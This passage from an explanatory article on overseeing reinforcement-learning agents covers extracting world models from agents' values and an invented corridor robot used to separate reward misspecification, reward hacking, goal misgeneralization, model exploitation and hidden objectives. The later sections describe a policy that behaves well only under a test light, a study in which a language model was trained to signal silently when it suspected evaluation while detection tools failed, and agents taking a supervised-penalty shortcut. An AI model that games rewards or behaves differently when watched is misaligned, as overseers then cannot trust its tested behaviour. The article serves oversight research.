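The agent supplies $Q_g$ and $V_g$, the overseer knows the reward $r_g$, and only $P$ is unknown. The paper's method, P-learning, starts with a guess for $P$ and adjusts it to reduce the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Q-learning does the reverse, adjusting $Q$ to fit the environment. P-learning never needs to sample the environment's transitions.

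In a finite, deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost any reward, because almost any reward gives each state a different value. The plain reward in the example is an exception, because it gives X and Y the same value. If outcomes are random, a guarantee generally needs at least as many goals as states. With too few goals, the simplest version of the method keeps its initial guess wherever the values don't determine the answer. An overseer could then mistake that guess for something the agent learned.

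The team tested this in FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms with 68 open squares. They extracted a model from each agent, trained a new policy inside it, and compared that policy with the best possible one on two goals the agent had never trained on.

| Version | Result of a move | Training goals | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always as intended | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | As intended half the time, otherwise to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
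| Teleporting | As intended, except that four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results had some help. The deterministic version added random noise to the reward so that no two squares would have the same value. In the windy version, the method was told that a move could only reach a neighbouring square or leave the agent where it was. The teleporting result is more surprising, because the theory guarantees success only with 68 goals.

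Reacher, the task with a two-jointed arm, has infinitely many states. The agent trained on only four goals, all positions for the arm's tip. Its Q-values were rather inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, where 0 is perfect, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. This is possible because P-learning relies on how values at successive steps relate to each other, which can be right even if the values themselves are too high or too low. Policies trained inside the extracted model were nearly optimal for new goals, including one that required the joints to turn at a set speed, even though the agent had never received a reward for speed.

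The team then trained Reacher agents with 42 different network sizes. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so the better agents almost always contained the more accurate models. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 earned high rewards despite poor predictions, but those predictions came from a separate model that each agent had learned. P-learning extracts knowledge from the agent's values, which may compensate for the separate model's errors in TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3.

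In another task, driving a car out of a valley, one agent trained on target positions and another on target speeds. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that agents with different objectives can learn similar models. But the two models also shared most of their errors, some of which could come from the extraction method used for both.

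P-learning requires an agent that learns Q-values and can see the full state. Most language-model agents don't have separate Q-values, and nobody has tested P-learning in very large environments.

### Which part reveals the most

In these experiments, values learned for many goals revealed the most about the rest of the agent. They yielded a world model good enough to find policies for new goals. This depended on knowing the reward for each goal, having enough goals, and the agent being good at reaching them. A policy that follows many instructions can also reveal a world model under similar conditions, but the overseer needs many more queries because each one shows only which action the policy chooses.

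A policy trained for a single purpose reveals much less. Its behaviour alone doesn't determine its goal or its world model, because the overseer needs to know one to recover the other. New environments can help to distinguish between possible goals, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, and new goals can help to distinguish between possible world models, as the second goal did for X and Y.

The reward is the easiest part to read when people have written it down. Together with the environment's rules, it shows what ideal behaviour would be, but it is a weak guide to what a trained agent will do in new situations. A world model on its own reveals even less about that, because it is compatible with any goal.

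A hidden objective is hard to infer. An overseer who gives the agent new goals can't assume that it is really pursuing them. Changing the environment reveals the true goal only if some change makes the agent act on it.

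## Five faults traced through one small agent

Reward misspecification, reward hacking, goal misgeneralization, model exploitation and hidden objectives are easiest to tell apart in an agent small enough to read in full. The invented robot below works in a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4 and starts at cell 2. In training, the parcel is always at cell 4. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9.

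```python
def reward(next_cell, parcel):
    return 1 if next_cell == parcel else 0

def policy(cell, parcel):               # +1 is right, -1 is left
    return +1 if parcel > cell else -1

def world_model(cell, move):            # walls at both ends
    return min(max(cell + move, 0), 4)
```

The robot learned its policy by practising inside the world model, and it now runs on the policy alone. A reward on the second move counts for 0.9, so fetching the parcel gives a return of 0.9. If the parcel moves to cell 0, the robot turns left and again earns 0.9.

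Each faulty version of the robot has two returns. The coded return is what the reward code gives out, and the intended return counts only parcels the robot actually reaches. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction in a set of small grid tasks, where a visible reward trains the agent and a hidden performance function scores what the designers want. The paper's two deep reinforcement learning agents learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the hidden function in tasks where it differed from the reward.

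| Planted fault | Training: paid / intended | What changes | Afterwards: paid / intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 / 0.9 | Parcel moves to cell 0 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Reward pays for reaching cell 4 | 0.9 / 0.9 | Parcel moves to cell 0 | 0.9 / 0 |
| Parcel detector also fires on an empty box | 1 / 0 | Parcel moves to cell 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Policy always moves right | 0.9 / 0.9 | Parcel moves to cell 0 | 0 / 0 |
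| World model omits a hazard at cell 3 | 0.756 / 0.756 | Second parcel appears at cell 0 | 0.756 / 0.756, where 0.81 is possible |
| Policy behaves well only under a test light | 0.9 / 0.9 | Light goes off | 0 / 0 |

### The same behaviour from a wrong reward and a right one

Changing the reward's only line to `return 1 if next_cell == 4 else 0` misspecifies it. Training on this reward can produce the policy `return +1`, which always moves right. When the parcel moves to cell 0, the robot still walks to cell 4 and collects the reward without fetching the parcel.

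Even with the correct reward restored, the robot can still learn `return +1` if the parcel stays at cell 4 throughout training. This fault is called goal misgeneralization, and it happens here because always moving right earns exactly as much in training as moving towards the parcel.

These two robots' rewards agree on every move they could make in training, so no training record can distinguish the robots. Reading their policies doesn't help either, since both are the same line. They can be distinguished by reading their reward functions, or by moving the parcel and checking the reward the code returns, which is 0.9 for the robot with the wrong reward function and 0 for the other.

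The two robots need different repairs. The robot with the wrong reward needs a new reward and then retraining. Varying the parcel's position won't help it, because always moving right earns the full 0.9 wherever the parcel is. The robot with the correct reward needs training with the parcel in varied positions, and rewriting its reward wouldn't help. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, an agent can also have both faults. A designer who corrects the reward but retrains with the parcel always at cell 4 may replace the first fault with the second.

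A little variation may not be enough. If the parcel is at cell 0 in 2% of training episodes, always moving right averages 0.882, only 0.018 below the best policy. A training algorithm that stops at nearly the best average could therefore keep the bad policy, although the same amount of variation greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. In one maze from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the cheese appeared at random within a region in the upper right corner, and agents relied on location unless that region was quite large.

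*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent on the layout where its return falls furthest short of the best possible. For the robot that always moves right, the shortfall is 0 with the parcel at cell 4 and 0.9 with it at cell 0, so training would concentrate on cell 0. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate training on the average return but not approximate training on the worst shortfall. In grid worlds, existing methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on random layouts did, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall. These methods measure the shortfall with the reward as written. If the reward is for reaching cell 4, the shortfall is zero in every layout, so the training would not correct the robot with the misspecified reward.

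Variation in training also has to cover the situation that matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields it could collect for protection. When training episodes lasted 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, and the agent learned to favour shields. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

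Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only when the agent is still capable of the intended task. A policy that consists of `return +1` arguably can't turn left, so the corridor is a borderline case. The CoinRun agents are a clearer example because they still dodged obstacles on the way to the wrong place.

### A parcel detector that accepts an empty box

In the reward hacking example, the reward depends on a camera-based detector: `return 1 if looks_like_parcel(next_cell) else 0`. The detector also fires on an empty box at cell 1. The box is only one move away, so the robot learns to go there and receives a reward of 1 for an episode in which it fetches nothing.

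The line of code names the right object, so reading it reveals no error. The overseer has to test the detector on objects whose identity they know, just as the rubric studies had to check what the grader actually gave credit for. Reading the policy also helps, because it shows the agent heading for the box. The return the agent receives is suspicious too, since no legitimate run from cell 2 can earn more than 0.9, but it would look normal if the box were as far away as the parcel.

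Robots increasingly learn from detectors like this. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the reward model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave full marks while the monkey was still in the air. *FailBench* (2026) finds that such judges are reliable when the outcome is visible from which object moved, but close to chance when success depends on physical contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model scored above 0.60 in balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50. Robots can learn to exploit these errors. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), when robots trained with general-purpose models as judges failed, it was mostly because they had learned behaviour that raised the predicted progress without completing the task.

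False alarms do more damage than misses, according to experiments in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019). A possible reason is visible in the corridor, where a detector that missed the parcel half the time would lower the average reward but leave the parcel as the only target. A false alarm creates a second target that is closer than the parcel.

In a reward machine, a false alarm can also mislead the robot about which stage it has reached. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) gives the example of a mining robot that mistakes another mineral for gold, heads for the depot and fails the task. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that if the machine updates its stage from one uncertain guess at a time, a single error carries over into every later stage.

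### A world model that omits a hazard

For model exploitation, the corridor needs a hazard. Half of all attempts to move from cell 3 to cell 4 now send the robot back to cell 2, but the world model still predicts that every attempt succeeds. The true values of cells 2 and 3 satisfy

$$V_2 = 0.9\,V_3, \qquad V_3 = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V_2$$

which gives $V_3 \approx 0.840$ and $V_2 \approx 0.756$. The world model predicts 0.9.

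So far the error has not affected any choice, because going right is the only way to reach the parcel. If the parcel moves to cell 0, the robot never enters cell 3 and earns 0.9 as before. The error matters if the parcel stays at cell 4 and a second one, with a reward of 0.9, is added at cell 0. In the model, going right is then worth 0.9 and going left is worth 0.81. The true values are 0.756 and 0.81, so a policy trained inside the model goes right when it should go left.

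*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as this kind of reversal, in which one policy scores strictly higher than another in the model but strictly lower in reality. It proves that when the agent can choose among all randomised policies, a model either ranks them all correctly or reverses at least one pair (leaving aside cases where every policy scores the same).

Small reversals may be tolerable, so the paper also limits their size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's predicted probabilities are wrong by at most $\delta$ for any state and action. With a discount of 0.9, its result rearranges to

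$$\varepsilon = \frac{90}{9 + 1/\delta}$$

where the model and reality can't prefer opposite policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each. The corridor's $\delta$ is 0.5, so $\varepsilon$ is about 8.2. That guarantees very little when the largest possible return is 10. Keeping $\varepsilon$ below 0.1 would require a $\delta$ of about 0.001. These are worst cases, and the reversal in the corridor is only about 0.05.

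The reward has nothing visibly wrong with it. The policy looks sensible too, since it goes for the more valuable parcel. To find the fault, the overseer has to compare the world model with recorded attempts to leave cell 3. Five attempts would miss the hazard about 3% of the time, and a rarer hazard would take many more attempts to find.

### A policy that depends on a test light

The last robot approaches the parcel when a test light is on and moves away from it when the light is off:

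```python
def policy(cell, parcel, test_light):
    towards = +1 if parcel > cell else -1
    return towards if test_light else -towards
```

With the light on, this robot earns 0.9 wherever the parcel is, so it passes the test that exposed the robot that always moves right. Its reward and world model are both correct. If the light was on throughout training, the reward never influenced what the robot does in the dark. The robot is only a partial example of a hidden objective, because nobody can ask it about its goal and get a misleading answer.

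Anyone who reads this policy will notice the condition, but the equivalent in a neural network is much harder to find. AuditBench's investigators often missed planted behaviours even with tools for reading activations. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools could detect that a model had recognised a test in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, but not to mention this belief in its reasoning. The sign's presence or absence gave them a label for each answer.

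When the system prompt identified the model as one trained to use the sign, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 14.8% of answers in real user conversations. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 94.3%. The team then tried ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a method that translates activations into words, and activation oracles, but none recovered the label reliably.

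Donnelly and colleagues call this an easy setting in several respects, because the model relies on obvious cues. But the label may be imperfect, since the original model said it suspected a test in 14.0% of cases on the harmful requests, while the trained model produced the sign in only 5.0%. If the sign misses some cases, the tools may be somewhat better than they appear.

Written reasoning is not a safe substitute. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that, when asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%. Unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it realises that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

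A gap between an agent's visible reward and its hidden score, which measures what the designers intended, doesn't prove that the agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. In one of Leike and colleagues' tasks, the visible reward subtracts 30 points for a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always subtracts them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the task without explaining the goal or the penalty. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, but all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The fault is in the reward, where a reader could see that the penalty depends on the supervisor.

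### What to compare each part with, and when

A reward can be wrong only relative to what its designers intended. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that if any reward might be corrupted in any way, an agent can't learn the true reward from the rewards it observes. In the corridor, the box and the parcel both give a reward of 1, so the observed rewards are equally consistent with either one being a false alarm.

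Designers can state their intent by ranking recorded runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, score a reward by how well it reproduces such a ranking. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, all divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the parcel is at cell 4 and there is one run to each end of the corridor. The designers prefer the run to cell 4. The reward for reaching cell 4 also ranks that run higher, so it scores 1. Adding the same two runs with the parcel at cell 0 lowers its score to 0, while the correct reward scores 1 on both pairs. This check can separate the two identical-looking robots before either is trained, if someone thinks to include a run with the parcel elsewhere.

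Reading a reward without such help is unreliable. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid task. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the agreement scores. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had another 11 practitioners tune an eight-weight reward for landing a spacecraft. Agents trained on the tuned rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of runs when the practitioner had seen the scores, and 20% when the practitioner had not. Both studies are small, but they suggest that even experts find it hard to predict an agent's behaviour from its reward formula.

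The reader judges a policy by whether it behaves acceptably, and has no trained policy to read until training has begun. The reader also has to consider situations that training left out, such as a parcel at cell 0 or, in Pong, an invisible opponent. A policy can also behave well for the wrong reason. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks, a model scored well for not resisting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

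The standard for judging a world model is more objective, because anyone can measure how the corridor works. An overseer can check a hand-written model before training and a learned one as soon as it exists.

The overseer can also read some parts at each decision. For the robot with a learned policy, the overseer can see the next move and the observation that led to it. The robot no longer uses its reward or its world model, so neither explains the move directly.

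### A robot that plans every move

If decision-time planning replaces the learned policy, then before each move the robot uses its world model and reward function to compare every sequence of four moves.

When the robot is rewarded for reaching cell 4, it walks right and gets an intended return of 0 once the parcel has moved. Correcting the reward line fixes this immediately, without retraining. An overseer can also read the plan before the robot moves and see that it ends at a cell with no parcel. With the faulty detector, the plan ends at the box, and the robot again fetches nothing.

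Here, the planner can't learn a habit of always moving right. With a correct reward and world model, it turns left when the parcel moves and earns 0.9. But many planners learn their reward function from experience. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of PlaNet, a planner that learns separate models of transitions and reward. If such a planner has only seen parcels at cell 4, its reward model may learn to assign reward to the cell rather than the parcel. The misgeneralized goal is then in the reward model, where an overseer can test for it. Ngo and colleagues warn that improving such an agent's world model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

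The missing hazard affects the planner directly. With two parcels, it goes right and gets a return of 0.756 when it could have got 0.81. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports a more striking case, in which a planner that had to get a ball into a cup tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup.

A planner's predictions can also be checked at every step. The first time cell 3 sends the robot back, the model has predicted cell 4 but the robot is at cell 2. *Dream-MPC* (2026) similarly compares predicted and actual returns on a task where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to a short planning horizon and perhaps to replanning at every step. Replanning alone doesn't help in the corridor, because the robot returns to cell 2 and makes the same plan again. It also has no learned policy or value network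 that might compensate for the error. Once someone corrects the probability in the model, the robot turns left.

The planner can still behave differently under the test light, with a return of 0.9 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. But the condition that causes this has to be in the reward, the world model or the search code. A reader can find it there if all three are ordinary programs. If the reward or the world model is a neural network, the condition may be as hard to find as in a learned policy.

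| Fault | Reward, compared with intent | Policy, compared with acceptable conduct | World model, compared with measured transitions | Robot that plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward pays for cell 4 | Shows the fault before training | Shows the wrong turn but not its cause | Shows nothing wrong | Same fault in the reward; the plan also shows it before each move |
| Detector fires on an empty box | Code looks right; testing the detector shows the fault | Shows the robot heading for the box | Shows nothing wrong | Same fault in the detector; the plan ends at the box |
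| Policy always moves right | Shows nothing wrong | Shows the fault after training, if the reader considers other parcel positions | Shows nothing wrong | No learned policy to hold it; a learned reward model can have the same fault |
| World model omits the hazard | Shows nothing wrong | Looks sensible | Shows the fault, given enough attempts from cell 3 | Same fault in the model; the first failed move also shows it |
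| Good behaviour only under the test light | Shows nothing wrong | Shows the fault in a program; inspection may miss it in a network | Shows nothing wrong | Condition must be in the reward, the world model or the search code |
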